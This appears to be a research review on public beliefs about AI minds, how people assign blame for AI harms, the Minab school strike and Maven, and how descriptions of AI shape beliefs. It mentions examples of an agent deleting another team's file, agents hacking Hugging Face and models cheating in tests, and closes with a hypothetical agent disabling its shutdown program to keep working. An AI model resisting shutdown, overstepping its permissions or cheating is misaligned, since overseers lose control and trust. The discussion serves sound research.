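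Beliefs about machine minds may still affect concern. Someone might worry about scams because of news reports but dismiss a machine takeover because they believe machines want nothing. If researchers asked only about concern in general, they would count that person as worried and miss the effect of the belief. To detect it, they would need to ask about each danger separately and compare people who hold the belief with people who don't. The belief should reduce fear of a takeover the most and fear of scams the least.

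### Whether anyone can be said to underestimate the risk

Specialists disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so there is no agreed figure that the public could be underestimating. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it below 1%. It is also unclear whether the public gives lower estimates than specialists. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median respondent put the probability of extinction from AI at 15%. In a large survey of AI researchers that Field cites, about 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, although the two surveys asked different questions.

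The argument that AI poses little risk because machines lack motives does not justify a low risk estimate. It ignores accidents and misuse, and it assumes that a system must feel a desire before it can pursue a harmful goal. But a low estimate alone doesn't show that people who deny machines feelings underestimate the risk. They may have reached a correct estimate through a bad argument, and LeCun's estimate is low too.

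Researchers can also directly test some of the beliefs behind low risk estimates. For example, a person who thinks AI agents never do anything their users didn't intend is mistaken, whatever the probability of extinction is.

The flaw matters most for people who think the risk is zero, as 13% did in the earlier Rethink Priorities survey. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will always be a harmless tool, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 1%. To get to zero, they would have to be certain either that AI will remain harmless or that no catastrophe could happen if it doesn't. Even if machines have no feelings, that isn't enough to justify being certain of either.

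## Whom people blame when an AI system does harm

AI systems have already contributed to some disasters, and people have to decide who should answer for them. In experiments, groups of people who on average see almost no feeling in an AI still give it part of the blame. This is surprising, because someone who thinks machines lack free will and feelings would have reason never to blame one, just as nobody blames a falling rock.

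### Four questions about one accident

Suppose a delivery robot turns into a cycle path and hits a cyclist, who breaks an arm. The city had created the path a month earlier and told the delivery company, but a manager put off updating the robot's map. An employee was supposed to watch the robot on a screen and stop it in an emergency, but had 30 other robots to watch.

The robot's turn, the old map, the manager's delay and the employee's divided attention all helped cause the accident. Most of the blame belongs to the manager, who knew about the path and could easily have had the map changed. The employee deserves less, because nobody can watch 31 robots properly. A court might still think the manager's first lapse too minor to punish. The company probably owes the cyclist compensation whether or not the manager is punished.

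Some answers can also change while others stay the same. If the city had opened the path overnight without telling anyone, the robot would still have caused the injury, but nobody at the company would be to blame or deserve punishment. The company might still have to pay, because many legal systems make some businesses compensate people they injure even when the business is not at fault.

Questionnaires can blur these distinctions. Someone who agrees that the robot was "at fault" may mean only that it was the part that went wrong, as a mechanic might say that the brakes were at fault.

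### How much blame people give to an AI

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three online studies from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents. In one story, photo software labelled pictures of a man's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

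On average, participants gave the AI 8% of the blame, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. They also saw little mind in the AI, rating it 1.6 out of 7 for having emotions and a personality, and 2.5 for being aware, planning and making intentional decisions. The 8% may be slightly inflated, because participants had to give each party at least 1%.

People who saw more mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less. Each extra point of perceived mind went with about 3.8 percentage points more for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. To test whether perceived mind caused this difference, Joo made the AI seem more human to some participants. In the second study, with 163 people, the humanlike AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog. In the third, with 101 people, it was Tony, a guitar-playing "fun-loving guy" who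 could make intentional decisions. Tony had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Other participants read about the same harm from an AI without a name or hobbies.

| | Fault from 1 to 7, humanlike AI | Fault from 1 to 7, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10% | 6% |
| Programmer | 6.1 | 5.8 | 25% | 23% |
| Company | 6.0 | 5.6 | 23% | 29% |
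| Team managing the AI | Not asked | Not asked | 30% | 31% |
| Government | 5.2 | 5.0 | 11% | 11% |

In both experiments, people blamed the humanlike AI more. They blamed the company less only in the third study, where the shares of blame had to add up to 100%. In the second study, where they rated each party separately, they blamed the company and the programmer slightly more, though these differences could be due to chance.

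When people must divide a fixed total of blame, one party's share can fall even if they blame that party as much as before. Suppose a person would rate the company's and the programmer's blame at 6 each and the AI's at 2. The company's share is then 6 out of 14, or 43%. If a humanlike description raises the AI's rating to 4, the company's share drops to 6 out of 16, or 37.5%.

The result for the company also depends on a lenient statistical test. In the third study, Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in a direction chosen beforehand, and obtained p-values of .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. The usual two-tailed tests would have almost doubled these values, so neither difference would have been significant. Joo had also not predicted which party would escape blame. The studies are reasonable evidence that a humanlike description makes people blame an AI more, but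 weak evidence that it makes them blame the company less. Joo warns that the result for the company depends on how people express their blame.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart asked how much people blame an AI system and its user. They gave 347 participants a story in which an AI system used a new fertiliser that might poison people, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were willing to blame the system, mainly if they thought it had been reckless, meaning that it knew about a substantial risk and went ahead. They were more likely to consider the system reckless when it was more sophisticated, and they then shifted some blame from its user to the system.

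To call an AI reckless, people have to think that it knew about a risk and acted anyway, but not that it had feelings or a soul. In experiments by Monroe and colleagues, perceived choice predicted blame, but having a soul did not. Nahmias and colleagues found that describing robots as conscious did not reliably make people hold them more morally responsible.

Joo's first study fits this explanation less well. When Joo analyzed both kinds of perceived mind together, each extra point participants gave the AI for emotions and personality went with about 4 more percentage points of blame for the AI, compared with 1 for awareness, planning and intention. But this was a correlation, and ratings of emotion and personality were so low that a few unusual participants may have strongly influenced it.

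### Judging a machine's actions like a person's

People may also judge machines by different standards. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested this with 625 people in the United Kingdom in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines described as having different levels of agency and experience. Participants then rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong Alice's actions were in nine incidents. In one, she dug through a grave that she had not noticed. In another, she gave female employees lower pay rises than equally good colleagues.

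The researchers used these ratings to estimate a formula for wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), all on scales from 0 to 1:

H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

Putting extreme values into the formulas shows what they imply.

| | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
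|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Serious deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

People seem to excuse a human for an accident but judge a machine mostly by the damage it does if they see it as low in agency, meaning less able to plan and act. They judge a machine they see as high in agency more as they would judge a person. The average gap between the formulas for humans and machines was 0.068 for low agency and 0.030 for high agency. Perceived experience had no effect that held up in both statistical models.

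When harm and intention are held constant, perceiving more agency in a machine makes people more lenient about accidents. But a story about a clever machine may make people think it meant to do harm, which would increase blame. That could be why Kneer and Stuart's participants blamed sophisticated systems more.

Zhang and colleagues measured wrongness, not blame, so their results are not directly comparable with Joo's. The two questionnaires also classified awareness differently. Joo counted being aware of one's surroundings as agency, while Zhang and colleagues counted being aware of things as experience. This difference may explain some of the apparent disagreement about whether agency or experience matters more.

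In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had done harm, even though they attributed hardly any mental states to them. They did not expect punishment to deter the machines or to give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which would rule out fines. At least some people apparently want to punish machines without first having any idea of what punishment could achieve.

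### Blaming the machine, the nearest person or nobody

One danger is that people blame the machine and the humans behind it escape blame. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident doctors in its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, though many residents were treating COVID patients. The list did include some administrators and people working from home. Joo recounts that the leadership apologised but attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Yet people had chosen the rules for the vaccine list and decided to use it.

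People may be especially ready to blame a machine when they have done something wrong themselves. Joo cites a 2024 paper by Dong and Bocian, who found that people held AI responsible for their own misdeeds but not for other people's. Believing that machines can be to blame may therefore be partly a convenient excuse.

The opposite danger is that people blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who suddenly had to take over from an automated system. In the delivery robot example,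 the moral crumple zone would be the employee who was watching 31 screens.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two drivers had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too forgiving of faults in automated cars. But a human who had a real chance to brake deserves blame, so the result is evidence of unfairness only if the human and the machine had similar chances to prevent the crash.

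People do not always blame the driver most. Joo also mentions research in which people who saw a vehicle as more autonomous put more blame on its manufacturer or the government.

People can also blame everyone too little. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring and found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced.

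That belief about the algorithm is probably correct, but it is a poor reason to excuse the company. A woman turned down for a job because a program marks down women's applications suffers the same loss as one turned down by an interviewer who dislikes women, and the company could have tested the program before using it. So believing that a machine has no mind can lead people to blame the company less, and Joo's results suggest, less firmly, that believing it has one can do the same. Persuading people that AI has no mind would therefore not reliably make them hold companies to account.

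These studies also predate AI agents like the one that deleted another team's file to free up storage. Such an agent may write out its reasoning as it works. If it writes that another team is using the file, people may find it much easier to say that the agent knew what it was doing, and may blame it more than they blamed photo software.

### Whether anyone is to blame

To say that people blame the wrong party, one must know who the right one is, and some philosophers argue that for certain harms there isn't one. This is the responsibility gap. The argument runs as follows:

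1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Nobody can foresee or prevent some of the harmful things that learning machines do.
3. A machine cannot be to blame.
4. For some harms that machines do, therefore, nobody is to blame.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer for the weapon's own choices, or the commander who could not control them. He also argued that blaming the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone be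 responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow's point about punishment relies on the lay belief that machines feel nothing. If a machine could suffer, this part of the argument would fail, although people might then object to building one for war.

Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) summarise the dispute over the responsibility gap in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, a paper mainly about AI art. Some scholars accept the gap, some think worries about it are overstated, and some want designers to take responsibility for their creations in advance.

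One objection to the argument is that blame doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular harm. A hospital that uses software known to miss one tumour in 50 can predict that some patient's tumour will be missed, even though it can't tell whose. If it doesn't arrange a second check, it is to blame for the missed tumours. This objection applies to many failures of current AI, because tests such as Gray Swan's already show how often particular models cheat, but it doesn't apply to a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect.

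For those failures, a company could accept responsibility beforehand as a condition of selling the system. That would settle who has to explain the failure and pay for it, but it is less clear that the company would deserve moral blame. Another option is to accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, as when lightning strikes a house, and compensate the victims anyway. Companies might then have less reason to understand their systems, though people can still be to blame for choosing to sell a system they don't understand.

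### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts thought the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from a nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. The finding does not establish whether the people who aimed at the building knew it was a school.

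The US government had published no findings of its own by late November. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was to blame, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's conclusions, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an unnamed official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May, the head of Central Command, which ran the war, said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

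Most of what is publicly known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The physical changes to the site are better documented. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the military base between 2013 and 2016, and that the site had a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But people briefed on the investigation told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command.

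An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no link to the main military database, according to a Chinese summary of US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

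The AI system was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and how. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school site for attack and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

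The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

According to the Chinese summary, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. If so, they relied too much on the system because they misjudged what it could do, a mistake they could have made without thinking it had feelings or free will. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

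A different account puts more blame on people. In The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources who spoke to CNN say that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts. Both accounts could be true of different staff or different software, but someone who ignores an alert has less excuse than someone who wrongly expects the software to raise one.

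| Party | Reported failure | What would help settle the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence staff | Left an old label on the site after an analyst noticed the changes | Whose job it was to copy such notes into the main database |
| Officers preparing targets | Ignored warnings and trusted Maven too much | Whether they saw the warnings, and had the time and authority to act |
| Senior officials | Cut the staff who assess civilian harm | Whether anyone had told them what the cuts would mean |
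| Palantir | Its software recommended the site | What it had told the military about Maven's ability to spot old data |

The table omits Maven itself because its last column would be empty. Investigators need to know whether Maven malfunctioned so that engineers can repair it, but that is a question about causes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed.

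Even so, some coverage emphasized the AI over other causes. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) names only the AI as a cause in its headline, though its summary also lists outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything, since the review was unreleased. A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the software had decided to attack a school.

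Blaming only the person who approved the target could be equally unfair. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was only his opinion. If he is right, that person is responsible for approving the strike, but how much blame they deserve depends on whether they could have discovered that the label was wrong. An officer with a few minutes and no access to the analyst's note would probably be a moral crumple zone. The commanders who set the pace, and anyone who dismissed a warning, would deserve much less sympathy.

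The strike, as reported, does not fit the responsibility gap, because outdated records are a familiar danger, an analyst had noticed the change, and people could have checked the site. Blame is hard to assign because so many people contributed. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In such cases each person can say that someone else should have caught the mistake, which may be true but does not clear them of blame.

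A government can compensate the families before anyone has worked out how to divide the blame among analysts, officers, officials and Palantir. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation for victims and, separately, for independent investigations that hold those responsible to account.

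## How descriptions of AI change beliefs, and what that means for risk communication

The fourth premise of the argument set out at the start was that changing people's beliefs about machines would correct their misjudgments. To test it, we need to know whether a new description of AI changes what people believe, and whether their judgments then improve.

### Three videos about language models

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people without technical training to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word, and the tool video gave tips for tasks such as summarising text. The companion video compared using a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", as quoted in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper by Chen,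 Kim and colleagues on the same experiment. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, that participants then gave language models for three kinds of mental capacity.

| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Emotional, such as feeling happy | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Bodily, such as getting hungry | 1.1 | 1.1 |

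The companion video raised ratings even for capacities it didn't mention. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference compared with no video. Ratings of emotion were near the bottom of the scale and could hardly have fallen, but ratings of cognitive capacities didn't fall either, though they had plenty of room to.

The videos also affected attitudes. People reported more trust in language models after the tool video (4.8 out of 7) than after the companion video (4.3), the opposite of what people who worry about humanlike AI would expect. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (5.0 against 4.5). Explaining that a chatbot only predicts words may therefore be a poor way to make people wary of it.

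Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and measured their reliance on a system's answers. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, reading a response from a fictional system called Theta before each one. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses contradicted themselves. One contained the claims that the Jamaican government had banned diving at the sunken city of Port Royal and that tour companies take divers there.

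Participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. But those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the responses that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% for participants overall.

Taking less advice from the self-contradicting responses would not, by itself, have raised anyone's score, because half of those responses gave the right answer. The researchers did not test whether any video made people better at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants got only about 45% of the questions right, perhaps because many of the correct answers were surprising. If real chatbots contradict themselves mostly when they are wrong, the machine video could be more useful outside the experiment.

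The companion video's lack of a visible effect on overall reliance is not surprising. People who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributed emotion made no detectable difference, much as in the experiment on country populations. But each extra point of attributed cognitive capacity was associated with only about three percentage points more agreement. The companion video had raised those ratings by half a point in the first experiment, so even if the link is causal, the video should have raised agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, which the second experiment was too small to detect.

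Using the system may also weaken the video's effect. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave lower ratings than those who rated them before (5.4 against 5.8).

### Why a news story changed nothing

In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people read a news story that described language models in either humanlike or computational terms. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to the models. Whichever version they read, people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything else they rated except robots for experience.

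The two studies agree more than they seem to, since computational language failed to lower people's ratings in both. They differ only on humanlike language, and the companion video went well beyond humanlike wording by comparing a language model to a friend who cares. Readers can easily ignore a metaphor in a news story, but people watching a video about friendship with a machine are more likely to consider whether the machine could be a friend.

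Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which would be easier after a video about companionship. Familiarity is another possible reason, since Chen and colleagues excluded people with technical knowledge and asked about language models in general, while Stone asked about ChatGPT, which many people had already used. Finally, the abstract of Stone's conference poster gives no effect size, so the news story may have had a small effect that the study missed. An experimenter could separate these explanations by making the same claim about the same chatbot in a video and in a news story.

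### Metaphors, product descriptions and trust

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and analysed 11,790 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). People also compared AI to a genie, a child, a god and, in 0.5% of answers, a thief.

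The researchers used language models to score each metaphor for warmth, competence and human-likeness. For human-likeness, they estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

These metaphors are weak evidence that more people saw a mind in AI. "AI is like a teacher" counts as humanlike because "he is a teacher" is more natural than "it is a teacher", but someone can compare AI to a teacher without thinking it feels anything. The AIMS surveys found no lasting rise in the share of adults who think some AI is sentient.

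People who used warmer or more competent metaphors reported more trust in AI, but the link with human-likeness was weaker. Age, gender, race, AI use and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor explained another 3%, and the metaphors' scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. Cheng and colleagues did not change anyone's metaphor, so people may have trusted AI because they saw it as a friend, or called it a friend because they already trusted it.

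Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god, and they hope that more accurate metaphors will prevent unwarranted trust. The first point is reasonable, but the second is doubtful. People can easily stop checking a tool that usually works, and they reported more trust after the tool video than after the companion video.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 954 people chose between paired fictional products. In each of the eight pairs, such as two legal advisers, one product was described in humanlike language and the other in plain language. The descriptions were assigned at random, so an overall preference for one style could be attributed to the wording rather than the products. When people chose the product they would trust more for their own use, they picked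 the humanlike description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), which is close enough to an even split to rule out a large overall effect.

People preferred humanlike descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in one of the two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Some said they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less damage, such as an app that recommends hobbies over one that handles investments. Participants said which product they would trust but didn't use either one, so the results can't show whether the wording would change how they handled a wrong answer.

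### Wording that moves credit and blame

In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500, and promoted it as the work of an algorithm. The French art collective Obvious had selected and printed the image, apparently using code that the programmer Robbie Barrat had put online. Barrat received none of the money, which went to Obvious.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested how descriptions of AI affect credit and responsibility. About 320 people read a story in which an artist used AI to make a picture that either sold at auction or broke copyright law. One version described the AI as the artist's tool, and the other described it as an artist. When the AI was described as an artist, people gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist.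 They divided the prize money or the fine among the humans in the same way under both descriptions.

Agent language led people to assign less responsibility to the person using the AI and somewhat more to its developer. This complicates the common objection that such language lets developers escape blame. The result makes sense if people think that a capable artificial artist must have had a capable maker.

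Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether describing an AI as an agent changes whom people hold responsible for its mistakes. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous cold remedy. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the remedy. The other version said only that Dr. A.I. generated the recommendation. According to their statistical model, the agent version made students hold the company less responsible, and made those with little experience of AI hold the AI more responsible.

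However, the average ratings hardly differed. The company scored 72 out of 100 in the agent version and 69 in the other, although it was predicted to score lower in the agent version. The AI scored about 50 in both. Averages summarize these ratings poorly because the ratings clustered at a few values, but a result that appears only in a particular statistical model of 122 students' answers needs a larger replication.

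| Experiment | Responsibility given to the AI | Responsibility given to its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | More with agent wording | More for the technologist |
| Petersen and Almor | More, only among people with little AI experience | Less in the model, slightly more in the raw averages |
| Joo | More for an AI with a name and personality | Less for the company only when shares had to add up to 100% |

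Agent language usually increases the blame people give to an AI, but its effect on the blame they give to developers is uncertain. How the sentence describes the people involved may matter more. In an earlier experiment that Petersen and Almor describe, readers of a story about a restaurant fire blamed a Mrs Smith more, and wanted her to pay more, when the story said she "toppled the candle" than when it said "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor's own non-agent story also left out who had caused the error. It stated that Dr. A.I. generated the recommendation but didn't mention anyone who had trained or tested it. Calling AI a tool doesn't draw attention to its makers unless the writer also says what they did.

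### Messages about catastrophic risk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely the audience thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

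Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54, or 61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

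The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to answer the second survey. There was no control group, so some people might have changed their answers simply because they had spent an hour thinking about the question or felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

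Even with a control group, the survey could not have shown that the audience's judgment improved, because nobody knows the correct probability. It also didn't include a question about whether AI could have goals or feelings, so its results can't show whether those who changed their minds had stopped believing that machines want nothing.

Advocates and campaigners have also tested messages, mostly to find out what will move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for example, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger outside their own experience. They don't name the belief that machines lack goals as one of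 the main barriers, so if they are right, correcting that belief would leave most of the resistance to messages about existential risk in place.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this story worked with conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups. Such tests show what people respond to, but a persuasive message could still leave people with a poor understanding of what AI systems do. The same limitation applies to *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post which reports that brief educational messages raised concern about catastrophic risk.

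The experiments with the fictional assistant Corion are better evidence of how descriptions change beliefs, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. In these experiments, calling Corion autonomous made it seem only slightly more threatening.

### Three strategies compared

Someone informing the public about AI could say that it has no mind, say that it acts like an agent, or describe what particular systems do and how often they fail, without taking a position on minds. No experiment described here compares all three approaches, so the table combines results from different studies with inferences.

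| Strategy | Reliance | Perceived risk | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that AI has no mind | Tested indirectly: the machine video made no overall difference | Tested on one fictional assistant: no reliable reduction. Inferred: may suggest that AI without motives is harmless | Tested: people blame a plain AI less than a humanlike one. Inferred: they may also excuse the company if nobody meant harm |
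| Say that AI acts like an agent | Tested indirectly: no overall change after the companion video | Tested: a small increase when the assistant was autonomous | Tested: usually more for the AI, with mixed results for its makers |
| Describe behaviour and failure rates | Partly tested: information about accuracy can change reliance | Inferred: depends on the failure and how often it happens | Inferred: keeps the makers in view if the description names them |

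The first strategy has problems with both accuracy and results. Most researchers think that today's AI systems probably have no feelings, which is a claim about experience. But "mind" also covers planning and working towards a goal, and many AI agents do both. A reader who is told that AI has no mind may conclude that an agent will stop at the first obstacle.

Agent language avoids that mistake but can cause others. If it makes a system seem more intelligent, people may accept more of its advice, whether or not the advice is good. It may also suggest that a machine has feelings, which could make people more forgiving when it apologises, as in the warehouse experiment. The companion video is an imperfect test of this strategy, because it describes a chatbot as a caring friend, which is very different from warning that an agent may work around a restriction.

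Telling people how often an AI fails has a clear advantage over telling them it has no mind, because they can use the failure rate to decide whether to rely on it more or less. Ben, in the example at the start, got 54 of the 100 disputed questions right with an AI that got 70 right, and 46 with an AI that got 30 right. If he knew those rates, he could accept every answer from the first AI and reject every answer from the second, and get 70 right both times, though he still couldn't tell which of an AI's answers were right. Telling him that neither AI has a mind would give him no reason to treat them differently.

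Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy changed how much people relied on it. But real people might not use a failure rate as well as Ben does here, since participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues adjusted their expectations only about half as much as the evidence justified. A rate for one model or task may also be wrong for another. Ben needs to know the AI's accuracy on questions where he and the AI disagree, which is usually lower than its overall accuracy.

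This strategy could raise or lower perceived risk. The same agent could accurately be described as cheating "in fewer than 1% of runs," which sounds reassuring, or "80 times a day," which sounds alarming. A fair description would give the failure rate, how often people use the system, and how much harm a failure does.

### Rewriting one sentence

The sentence "The AI wanted to avoid being shut down" could describe an imaginary test in which a company called Norvale gave its agent a large set of files to sort and instructed it to allow a shutdown at any time. In 7 of 100 runs, the agent disabled the shutdown program and went on sorting.

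| Strategy | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| No mind | "The AI is only a program and wants nothing, but it generated commands that kept it running." |
| Agent | "The AI noticed that it was about to be shut down and disabled the shutdown program so that it could finish its task." |
| Behaviour and failure rate | "In 7 of 100 test runs, Norvale's AI agent disabled its shutdown program and went on sorting files, although Norvale had told it to allow a shutdown." |

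The original is short and vivid, and it correctly suggests that the agent might try again. But readers can't tell whether "wanted" means that the agent worked towards staying on or that it feared being switched off. They might also think this happened every time.

The no-mind version keeps readers from imagining a frightened machine. However, "only a program" makes the event sound like a harmless glitch, and the sentence leaves out Norvale and the fact that the commands helped the agent finish its task. Readers who already believe that AI is harmless because it has no motives could take this version as confirmation.

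The agent version explains why a system might resist a shutdown without fearing it, which makes it the most useful for predicting what the agent will do next. But it states a purpose that the test hasn't established. The testers could check this by trying to shut the agent down after it had finished sorting. If it still disabled the program, "so that it could finish its task" would be wrong, or at least incomplete. This version also leaves out Norvale, making the AI the only actor in the sentence.

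The behaviour version gives readers the rate, the instruction the agent broke and the company's name. It is also the longest and least memorable version, and some readers will find 7 out of 100 reassuring. Readers don't learn why the agent disabled the program or whether it would get round a second obstacle.

A writer can fix much of this by adding results, without deciding whether the agent wanted anything. If the testers restored the shutdown program during those seven runs and the agent disabled it again in five of them, readers could learn from that how persistent the agent was. If Norvale knew about the results and released the agent anyway, the writer could begin a sentence with "Norvale released" so that readers know whom to ask about the release.
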